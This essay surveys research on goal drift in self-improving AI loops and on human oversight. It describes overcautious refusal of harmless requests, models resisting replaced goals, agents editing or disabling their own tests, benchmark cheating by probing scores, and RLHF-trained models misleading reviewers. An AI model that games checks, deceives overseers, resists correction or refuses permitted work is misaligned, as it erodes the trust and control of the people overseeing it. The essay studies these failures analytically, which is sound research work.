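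*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model picks up a goal from another model's transcript. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while under pressure from messages and news to cut emissions instead. The researchers measured drift on a scale from 0, with all the money in investments that suited the instructions, to 1, with all of it in the others. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, while the newer models stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps.

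The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini manage the fund for 30 steps, gave its transcript to the newer models, and had them take over for another 10. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when working alone, continued the drift and generally made it worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to maximising profit. Results varied a lot from run to run, and a second simulation, about ranking patients in an emergency room, suggested the effect depends heavily on the setting.

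This matters for self-improvement because agents often start from their predecessors' records. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, examine logs of earlier test runs. A laboratory could test a new model from a blank start, find no drift, and still see the model drift once it takes over work in progress.

Menon and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which a model keeps its old goal after people try to replace it. They let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched. So a goal can persist even when the system has no elaborate reason to protect it.

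### Tests that the system writes itself

A loop can also lose its goal if the system controls the evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent disabled a check that people had written. A system that writes its own tests may write ones that its latest version passes, without having to disable anything.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both its playing program and the tests that measured it. The researchers also measured each program's real performance under slightly different game conditions that the model could not see.

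In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 programs played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on its own tests in every game, including Seaquest, where the real score was zero.

The figure of 15 slightly overstates the problem. Six of those programs played Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21, so they could hardly do meaningfully worse than random. Many of the others had probably never found a good strategy, which is incompetence rather than drift. A run in Breakout shows drift more clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a program that scored 17.6, and its later edits lowered the score to 7.5, raised it to 18.1 and finally left it at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of the model's own tests throughout.

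Guo and colleagues prove a limit on what an agent can learn from such tests. Let *d* measure how different the evidence visible to the agent looks after good and bad changes, where 0 means it looks identical and 1 means the agent can always tell them apart. For any rule based only on that evidence, the rate of rejecting good changes plus the rate of accepting bad ones is at least 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.2, the two rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them must be 40% or more. The limit comes from missing information, so it applies even to an agent with honest intentions. But the proof doesn't establish how small *d* is in practice, and good tests would make it larger.

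One remedy is a hidden audit that people set up outside the agent's control. It compares each new program with the current one and rejects the new one if it is clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the program passed. In tests on Breakout, the audit raised the final score of Gemini 3 Flash's programs from 7.9 to 30.0, about equal to the human reference score.

A smaller comparison gave each method the same number of attempts. Four models averaged 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the hidden audit. They averaged 13.9 when the loop used the agent's own tests but went back to the previous program whenever a new one failed. Most of the benefit therefore came from going back to the previous program, and the hidden audit added a little more. The audit was also wrong in one run, where it accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered real performance from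 17.6 to 13.8.

An evaluator can stop working even if nobody rewrites it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) examines a judge on the platform of the researchers' employer, the software company Uniphore. The judge was a language model instructed to score sets of training data and penalise those dominated by a few tasks. The version the company was using gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. It gave the same score after the researchers deleted every mention of balance from its instructions. The platform had treated the judge as working because it always returned a score. Nine of the 37 arrangements tested failed in this way, all with the smallest of three judge models.

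### When deployment changes the world

Suppose a laboratory improves a model that writes job applications, and scores each version by how often recruiters invite the applicant to an interview. The score is a fair guide while few applicants use the model. Once most of them do, recruiters receive hundreds of similar applications and start looking for something else. The score still measures what impressed recruiters before the model became popular, so the improvement loop may keep a version that is now worse for applicants. The model's success has made the goal and the tests misleading, even though neither has changed.

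Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulations in *When Better Gets Worse*. They compared an easily computed score for each proposed update with the update's result after the surrounding world had responded. They used 90 starting points, 30 in each of two simplified forms of poker and 30 in Melting Pot, a collection of games for several AI players. At each point, the loop could choose one of several updates or make no change. In 51 of the 90 cases, no top-scoring choice was also best after deployment.

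In a further experiment with one of the poker games, the other players had different amounts of time to adapt. When they had one step, 2.5% of the updates that looked like improvements made things worse. With eight steps, 51.7% did.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in AI development. Poker opponents profit by exploiting any change in a player's strategy, whereas the users of a coding assistant usually want it to succeed. The 51 cases also include every disagreement about the best choice, even when the loop would lose little by choosing wrongly. But the experiments show that a fixed, honest evaluator outside the system's control can become misleading, so locking the evaluator would not have solved the problem.

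A score can be accurate overall and still be wrong about the changes a loop proposes. Wang and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Suppose ten versions have true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the score is right about all of them except two neighbours, whose values it swaps. Its average error is about 0.02 and its ranking has a correlation of 0.99 with the true one, so a laboratory that checked it on a broad sample of versions would probably consider it excellent. But if the loop proposes replacing the better neighbour with the worse one, the worse one will score higher and the loop will accept it.

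The highest-scoring update is certain to be the best only if the best update outperforms every alternative by more than twice the score's largest error. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using expensive, realistic tests where they are most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, the average loss from choosing wrongly was 0.0055 with this approach and 0.0435 when tests were spread evenly. The improvement was also large in one of two poker games but small in the other, and the main Melting Pot result was inconclusive.

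Testing a change realistically can mean trying it on real users, who may be affected before anyone has decided to keep it. In Wang and Qi's controlled experiments, three changes to an airline service agent's instructions altered the outcome of 17% of tasks, beyond normal variation, while they were in use. Some outcomes improved and others got worse. Going back to a saved copy of the instructions restored the agent's behaviour, but it could not undo what the agent had already done, such as cancelling someone's booking.

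### When the goal's terms lose their meaning

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory starts a self-improvement loop whose goal is to solve the problems of as many users as possible. At first, the system's model of the world has a single category of users, all of them people. Twenty rounds later, most requests come from other AI agents, and the system has learned to distinguish people, agents working for people, and agents working for other agents. The original goal doesn't specify which of these count as users, because nobody needed the distinction when they wrote it.

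An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. If people define a goal using one ontology and the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The agent then has to translate the goal into its new ontology before it can plan, and different translations can lead to different behaviour. Preserving the goal doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can be entirely committed to its old goal and still not know what that goal requires.

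For simple models with finitely many states, de Blanc suggested matching the old states to the new ones so that the two models behave as similarly as possible, then carrying the old values across. In the example, this method would probably count an AI agent as a user, because it sends requests and responds to answers much as a person does. But people wanted the system to serve users because users had needs. An agent working for another agent may have none, so matching by behaviour can preserve a term's outward meaning but lose the reason people cared about it.

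The evidence for this kind of drift is mostly theoretical. De Blanc's examples are very small, and a language model that learned concepts from human writing may handle a new case sensibly or ask people what they meant. Still, terms such as "user", "harm" and "work" already have unclear boundaries, and self-improving AI could create many cases where it is unclear whether they apply.

### What a drift index measures

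Developers would find drift easier to control if they could measure it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a system's current answers with those of the first version:

Index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in distribution + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

A program estimates the change in meaning by turning each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The change in distribution refers to how answers vary over many runs, and structure refers to features such as length and the use of lists. The researchers set the index's weights using a small sample of answers that people had labelled as drifting or not. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

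Comparing each version with the first rather than the previous one is sensible, because many small changes could otherwise add up unnoticed. But the index doesn't measure distance from what people need. It will be close to zero if the first version often invented facts and the twentieth invents them in the same style, and it will go up if a later version stops inventing them. Completely reorganising an answer without changing its content can also add as much as 0.21, almost half the amount needed to stop the process. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a fundamental mismatch with human values already present in the first version.

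The tests covered 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. The system improved by revising its answers in response to prompts for up to 20 rounds, with no retraining. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. The drift index rose early, levelled off after three to five rounds, and stayed below the limit on average. This is some evidence that drift does not always keep growing.

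A low index can miss many rule violations. The truthfulness tasks averaged 0.354, well under 0.44, yet a separate check found 170 violations of explicit rules, 91 of which were fabrications. The experiment also had no comparison group without the safeguards, so it can't show that the safeguards prevented any drift. Some of its statistics need caution as well, because the paper puts the share of tasks that settled within the limit at 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

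### A loop that reduced reward hacking

The strongest evidence that drift is not inevitable comes from Weco AI's AIDE². Srikanth and colleagues saw reward hacking fall during the system's eight-day run.

In AIDE², an outer agent proposes rewrites to the code of an inner research agent. Every candidate had the same budget and the same tasks, which involved training machine-learning models, improving methods for optimisation problems, and improving the code around language models. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. The last of the seven accepted rewrites came at step 85, so the gains did not all come at the start. Two further complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

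The improvements carried over to tests not used in the selection. Higher is better in the first three columns of the table.

| Agent | Programming contests | Machine-learning competitions | Weather forecasting | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 55% |
| After 47 steps | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 39% |
| Final version | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 39% |

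In the last column, a graphics-chip program counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster when run alone but crashed or lost over half of that gain during real training. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the improvement.

One of the changes is relevant to the worry that systems will alter their own tests. A faulty scoring script failed every test case whenever a single one failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. This is encouraging, but the repair probably also raised the agent's grade, so it doesn't show what the system would have done if an honest repair had lowered the grade.

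The result has other limits. Weco AI developed the system, ran the tests and built the human-made agent used for comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable. The run changed only the code around fixed language models, so traits could not spread through retraining as the goblins did. People chose the tasks and hidden grades, which stayed fixed. The run also did not include users who might change their behaviour in response to a new version. AIDE² is therefore good evidence that a loop with a stable outside score need not become more prone to reward hacking, but it hardly tests what happens when the score no longer matches what people need.

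Srikanth and colleagues did not establish whether self-improvement compounds. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of proposing rewrites and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each ran the loop three times for 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive. In the main run, the human-built agent had proposed all 99 rewrites, so any drift that arises when each new version designs the next could not build up.

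## What people in the loop can correct

People had only a small part in the AIDE² run, and Weston and Foerster want them to do much more. Under co-improvement, people would work with AI systems at every stage, from choosing problems and building benchmarks to running experiments and writing up results. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. Each claim needs its own argument, because co-improvement could turn out to be only one of the two.

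### Would working together be faster?

The argument for speed has four premises:

1. Much more capable AI depends on new methods that nobody has found yet.
2. AI systems are not yet good enough to find them alone.
3. People and AI systems have different strengths.
4. AI systems will become better research partners if developers train them for it.

If all four are true, a team of people and AI should make the next discoveries sooner than AI alone.

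To support this, Weston and Foerster point to past advances that combined new data with a new method, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a neural network trained on it. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before they found these combinations, so anything that improves research should speed up finding the next ones. AI became better at coding after developers worked hard on that skill, and Weston and Foerster expect the same for research collaboration.

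These examples don't show that a mixed team is faster than AI alone, because the researchers who built AlexNet had no autonomous AI to compete with. The second premise will also probably stop being true eventually. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and if it becomes better at every part of research, consulting people may only slow it down. The claim about speed is most plausible for the near future, and nobody knows how long it will remain plausible.

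Training AI to collaborate is meant to address goal misspecification, but it could also suffer from it. Weston and Foerster propose new benchmarks for collaboration skills, along with training data and methods to improve results on them. A model trained this way would again be optimizing a score. If the score came from researchers' ratings of their AI partner, for example, the model could raise it by praising their ideas. Weston and Foerster say that the aim is better research rather than more papers, but someone still has to decide how to measure "better research".

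### Would it be safer?

The argument for safety needs different premises:

1. An autonomous loop can pursue a goal that leaves out what people need.
2. People who take part in every round can see where the research is going.
3. They will recognise when it moves away from what people need.
4. They can change its direction, and will do so even at some cost.

The first premise has good support from theory and from experiments in which scores rose without real improvement. The second is plausible because someone who helped design an experiment usually understands it better than someone who reads a summary.

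The third and fourth premises are much less certain, and Weston and Foerster say little about either. A researcher may accept a change because the score rose, just as an automatic acceptance rule would. A researcher who does see a problem may work for a company that would lose customers by fixing it. Weston and Foerster mostly claim that people would have "more opportunities to guide this process", which is hard to dispute but weaker than claiming that the result will be safer.

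If co-improvement is faster than autonomous self-improvement, companies have a selfish reason to adopt it. If it is only safer, a company that adopts it alone could fall behind its competitors, so it may take an agreement or a law to make it common.

Co-improvement would not permanently avoid the autonomous loop either. Weston and Foerster expect it to end, "like in the self-improving paradigm", with a superintelligence able to improve itself. They also want people to remain a necessary part of all kinds of decisions. Both are possible if the system could improve itself but people never let it do so alone. Weston and Foerster don't explain what would keep people from letting it do so once it no longer needed their help. If it did start to improve itself alone, its goal would by then have to be good enough to leave uncorrected. Co-improvement would have given people more time, and more capable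 assistants, to get the goal right.

### Will anyone choose this path?

The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton expect an "era of experience" in which AI systems learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results. In passages that Weston and Foerster quote, they write that AI will "autonomously design and conduct experiments" in fields such as medicine and materials science, and admit that this leaves people fewer opportunities to intervene.

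Both sides therefore accept that autonomy has a drawback. The main argument for autonomy is that an AI that waits for a person after each experiment can't learn faster than that person works. Experience also reliably corrects some mistakes. If the AI predicts that a new material will bear a load and the material cracks, the test shows that the prediction was wrong. But the test can't show whether anyone needed the material, so experience is much better at correcting beliefs than goals.

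In *Import AI 437*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He says researchers who see automated AI research coming are perhaps "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist".

Clark doesn't argue for this in detail, but his company, Anthropic, provides some evidence. Claude leads a fast-growing share of Anthropic's research and development, although people still supervise that work. Anthropic's practice in 2026 was somewhere between the two paths and moving towards autonomy.

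### Who decides at each stage

How much people can correct depends on where in the loop they take part. The table compares an autonomous loop, a loop that people audit, and full collaboration.

| Stage | Autonomous loop | Loop with human audit | Full collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The system chooses after the first instruction. Nobody catches a question that has gone out of date. | People choose at the start. They catch an outdated question only if the audit covers the purpose as well as the results. | People and AI choose together. They can catch a neglected need before work starts. |
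| Score | The system keeps the first score or writes its own. It can catch a bad score only with the help of some other measure. | People write the score. They can catch a missing need once the results show the loss. | People and AI revise the score as they go. They can catch a missing need early, if someone thinks of it. |
| Proposal | The system proposes. Nobody catches a preference that it adds. | The system proposes. People catch unwanted preferences only in the changes they sample. | Either side proposes. People can question a change that follows the wrong reading of the goal. |
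| Evaluation | A program or model judges, and catches only what it measures. | People check some of the judgments. They can catch faulty tests and tampering. | People also judge the work themselves. They can catch poor work that passes the tests. |
| Acceptance | A rule keeps the higher score. Nobody catches a bad tradeoff. | People approve releases. They can catch a bad tradeoff, perhaps many rounds late. | People and AI discuss important changes. They can catch a bad tradeoff before the next round builds on it. |

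In the earlier example of frame lock-in, the loop keeps reducing broken features after programmers have come to need help understanding the code instead. An auditor would probably notice this by talking to a few programmers, but not by checking only whether the tests were sound. In full collaboration, a researcher who used the model every day might bring it up when the team next chose a problem. This researcher has more chances to notice, but a good auditor could still do better than a researcher who never thinks about the users.

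Involving people in everything also takes a lot of their time. If a loop proposes 1,000 changes a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take 250 hours, which is more than six full-time people work in a week. A laboratory might instead review a random sample of 50. If ten of the 1,000 changes share a serious fault, that sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

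People choose problems and scores much less often than a loop proposes changes, but each choice affects every later round. An hour spent examining what the score leaves out may therefore prevent more trouble than an hour reviewing more changes.

### Treating the goal as evidence

A system could make people's job easier by treating its instructions as incomplete and bringing doubtful cases to them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2016, now called an assistance game. In this game, a person and an AI receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what they want, but the AI has to work it out from what they say and do. Because the AI's payoff depends on what the person wants rather than what the instructions literally say, it can have a good reason to watch, ask, or let the person stop it.

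A year later, Hadfield-Menell and others applied the same thinking to written scores and called it inverse reward design. An ordinary system treats its score as the definition of success. Under inverse reward design, the score is evidence about the intended goal. The system assumes that people chose a score that would lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, and then applies Bayes' rule:

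P(goal | score) ∝ P(score | goal, situations people had in mind) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal becomes more probable if people with that goal would likely have chosen this score.

Suppose a laboratory scores its model by the share of tests that its code passes. The laboratory might want only working code, or it might also want people to be able to read it. The model starts by assigning each possibility a 50% probability. If the model's code was always readable when the laboratory chose the score, the laboratory would have chosen the same score with either goal, so the score is no evidence about readability and the probabilities stay at 50%. Later, the model finds a way to pass more tests with unreadable code. An ordinary optimiser would give readability no weight and go ahead, but this model would assign a 50% probability to spoiling something people care about.

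Now suppose the laboratory had seen plenty of unreadable code and still left readability out of the score. A laboratory that didn't care would always leave it out, and one that did care might forget it one time in ten. The probability that readability matters then falls from 50% to about 9%. So the model needs both the score and information about the circumstances in which people wrote it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. A robot's designer had set rewards for different kinds of ground but had considered only worlds without lava. In a new world with lava, a robot that took the rewards literally would walk across it, while one that treated them as evidence of what the designer wanted, and planned cautiously where that evidence was weak, went around. The test shows how the method works, but not that it would work for "solve AI", because real goals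 are far harder to list than types of ground.

### When a system should ask

Imagine a system with two readings of an instruction. Acting on the right one is worth 10, acting on the wrong one costs 20, and asking a person costs 1. If the system's confidence in its preferred reading is *p*, it expects acting to yield

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

If the person always answers correctly, asking yields 10 − 1 = 9.

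| Confidence | Acting | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 |
| 96.7% | 9 | 9 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9 |

At 60% confidence, the system should clearly ask. Above about 96.7% (29/30), it expects to do better by acting, and it stops asking.

That is sensible only if the system's confidence is justified. Suppose it reports 98% confidence in cases of this kind but is right in only 60% of them. By its estimate, acting earns 9.4 on average, but acting actually earns −2, which is 11 less than asking would have earned. The system's own reasoning would never reveal the mistake, because acting is the right choice each time according to its figures.

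Current models give some reason to worry about this. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that coding agents had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the team's tests on standard benchmarks, leading models remain poor at judging whether they have succeeded at a task, even as they succeed more often.

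The system's decision to ask also depends on how much it loses by asking. If that loss is *c*, the system stops asking once its confidence exceeds 1 − *c*/30, which is 80% when *c* is 6. A faster loop forgoes more work for every hour it waits for a reply, so *c* is larger and the system stops asking sooner. Higher stakes make it ask for longer. If the wrong reading lost 200 instead of 20, the system would keep asking until it was about 99.5% sure.

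People also give wrong answers, and may not have made up their minds. If they are right 90% of the time and the system does what they say, asking is worth 6 instead of 9, and the system stops asking once its own guess is about 87% likely to be right. A question can also leave out what the person wants. Someone asked to choose between a faster model and a cheaper one has no chance to say that they would like one that explains its answers.

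Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised a more general objection. An AI that defers to people only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it believes it has learned everything it can from them. If it is mistaken about which goals are possible, it may become certain of a wrong one and ignore their protests. Assistance games therefore make a system easier to correct while it is still learning and considers something close to the right goal possible. People also have to respond before the damage is done, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof about regular updates to a score.

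### What human feedback improved

Not many experiments compare AI research with and without human help. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) does so with a system that takes a person's research idea, reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a report. In autonomous mode, people supply only the idea, while in co-pilot mode a researcher also checks the work after each stage and approves it or sends it back with notes.

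Volunteer PhD students graded 15 papers that the system had written autonomously, five with each of three OpenAI models. Other researchers then each guided the system through two papers, one on a topic of their choice and one from the original list, and outside researchers graded the results. The study compares the guided papers with the average for all three models. The guided papers mostly used o1-mini, so the fairer comparison is with o1-mini's own autonomous papers:

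| Criterion | Autonomous, o1-mini | With human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.7 | 2.38 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Presentation (out of 4) | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.13 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 |

Human feedback made the papers sounder and easier to read, but hardly changed their significance or contribution to the field. Their scores stayed well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the researchers concentrated on making the papers presentable. The sample was also small, apparently only four researchers, since the averages for the guided papers fall on quarter points within each group of topics.

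The researchers who guided the system scored the same papers lower than the outside graders did, at 4.13 overall. They rated the experiments 2.38 out of 5, while people grading o1-mini's autonomous papers had rated the experiments in those papers 3.2. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. Only the person who wanted something specific can tell whether the system did it, even if an outside grader can judge whether the paper is good. With so few people, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to ask those who set a goal, as well as neutral judges, whether a loop is meeting it.

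Automatic reviewers would have missed the problem. They gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, above the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper, while people gave them 3.8. In a loop that relied on the automatic scores, there would have been little indication that the papers needed improvement or that the system needed help.

### Tasks with a good benchmark

Agents have done much better on problems where a program can grade the answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method closes between the weak model and a strong model trained on the correct answers.

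In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude agents scored 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production training, the gain could have been due to chance.

People designed the tests and kept repairing them. The agents found several ways to cheat. For example, they changed their answer to a single question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers patched the tests, the agents found new tricks. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

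A few months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave Claude agents ten faults, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information, to fix in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on three to five benchmarks, and sharing the results. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

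For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, on deception it closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the people.

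Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct contest. The agents could test an idea, see the result and try again, while the researchers submitted each idea once. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Still, the result shows that agents can search many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

The same study tested whether people could help the agents by suggesting a direction. Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. They tried a wider range of methods at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 attempts. All the agents had read the same research literature, most of it presumably by people, so the experiment tests the value of one extra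 human idea, not of human ideas in general.

Wen and colleagues had found something different in April. Their agents did much better when each received its own vague research direction, because agents without one mostly tried the same few approaches. A detailed workflow made them perform worse. The two studies' results could differ because of the newer model, the different tasks, or the difference between a vague direction and a specific idea. A vague direction that keeps agents from all trying the same thing may be more useful than a detailed plan, but two experiments aren't enough to establish this.

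### What people contributed to the benchmarks

The agents in the August study still needed people, who chose the faults, the benchmarks and the limits on what a method could damage. Further tests by Chen, Wen and Kirchner show how much those choices mattered.

In one test, the agents tried to make a model resist instructions hidden in the text it was reading, but saw only one benchmark instead of several. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

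A second test shows what happens to a need that the score leaves out. Some agents had to make a model refuse harmful requests. The easiest way is to make it refuse nearly everything, which makes it useless to people with ordinary questions. The researchers had foreseen this and rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without this limit, the loop would have selected the methods that made the model less helpful.

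Another limit was too loose, because a limit protects a need only against losses that its test can detect. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. But they tested instruction-following with only 200 questions, so they could detect a loss only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance may explain some of this, but it is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

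### Questions without a settled score

In the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio described, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a much less settled task. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a conference paper on one of two questions from unpublished research. One was whether changes to a model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and additional computing power.

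The original papers' authors gave one result a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not work. The author who reviewed that paper called this conclusion "a huge leap".

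The agents seem to have lacked a sense of which criticisms mattered, which an experienced colleague might have provided in a short conversation. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points that the human experts later made. But the reviewer listed the serious flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They had more than half of their credit left, so they could have abandoned the approach and started again. The problem wasn't cheating, since Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking and the agents willingly gave up impressive claims that their experiments didn't support.

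This was close to the human audit stage of the loop. People chose the question and judged the final paper. Otherwise, they gave the agents only technical help, extra time and a request for clearer writing. They caught the failure in the audit, but only after six days.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the experiment. It covered only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and had answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the organisers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same problems, so the original setup is less likely to be the cause, though newer models may still do better.

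### Where human guidance matters most

Together, the experiments suggest that agents need little guidance when they have a good score to optimize, and that people matter most when nobody has settled what a good result looks like. Anthropic's agents fit the first half of this pattern, since they beat people on benchmarks and gained nothing from human starting ideas. The rejected papers seem to fit the second half.

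However, the second half is much weaker than it looks. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test agents working with human guidance, so they showed that agents failed alone, not that human guidance would have prevented the failures. *Agent Laboratory* did test agents with human guidance, and the feedback barely changed the significance or contribution of its papers, the least settled qualities on the list. Its models were much older and often couldn't do what the researchers asked, so better ones might respond more to the same advice. The tasks also differ in length and difficulty, as well as in how clearly anyone can score them.

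A better test would give the same open-ended questions to agents working alone, agents with a final audit and agents with a human partner throughout. Graders would compare the results without knowing which group produced them. The test would also need to count the partner's hours, because Weston and Foerster's claim about speed depends on whether those hours would have been more useful elsewhere.

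The evidence is better for involving people in choosing the score. In the August study, people chose several benchmarks instead of one and set a limit on refusing harmless requests. These choices made a large difference to which methods survived. The stage-by-stage comparison also suggests that an hour of human attention helps most at this stage. But the August study didn't compare people with AI systems at choosing benchmarks, so it doesn't show that only people can do it well.

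None of these studies measured whether AI met human needs. *Agent Laboratory* and Kirgis and colleagues assessed whether papers met the standards of a research conference, and the April experiment measured how accurately a model predicted labels. The August study came closest because it tested models for deception, flattery and leaks of private information, which can all hurt people. But it didn't follow the models' users to find out whether they got better advice, kept their privacy or were otherwise better off. The studies therefore provide evidence on whether people can help AI do better research, but Weston and Foerster's claim about safety still rests mainly on argument.

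## What careful oversight still cannot specify

Attentive, well-meaning people who take part in every stage of a self-improvement loop could correct a good deal, but several problems would remain. Their approval is a score that the system can learn to raise, and the loop can produce more work than they have time to review. What people do isn't enough to determine what they value, and different people need different things. The system can also change what people want. Finally, the people who run it have aims of their own.

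### Approval is also a score

A laboratory that distrusts its automatic tests might ask people to judge the results. If the self-improvement loop then keeps whichever version they approve of, a system can succeed by doing better work or by making its work look better.

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing. They gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to check each program.

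| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reviewers took care, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing a few more tests for them, but its faulty programs often passed every test and were also harder to read. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was at fault.

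The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and a reviewer with a whole day would have caught more. The programming reward was designed to imitate a hurried reviewer, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple tests. Still, a loop that proposes changes every few hours will mostly get hurried reviews.

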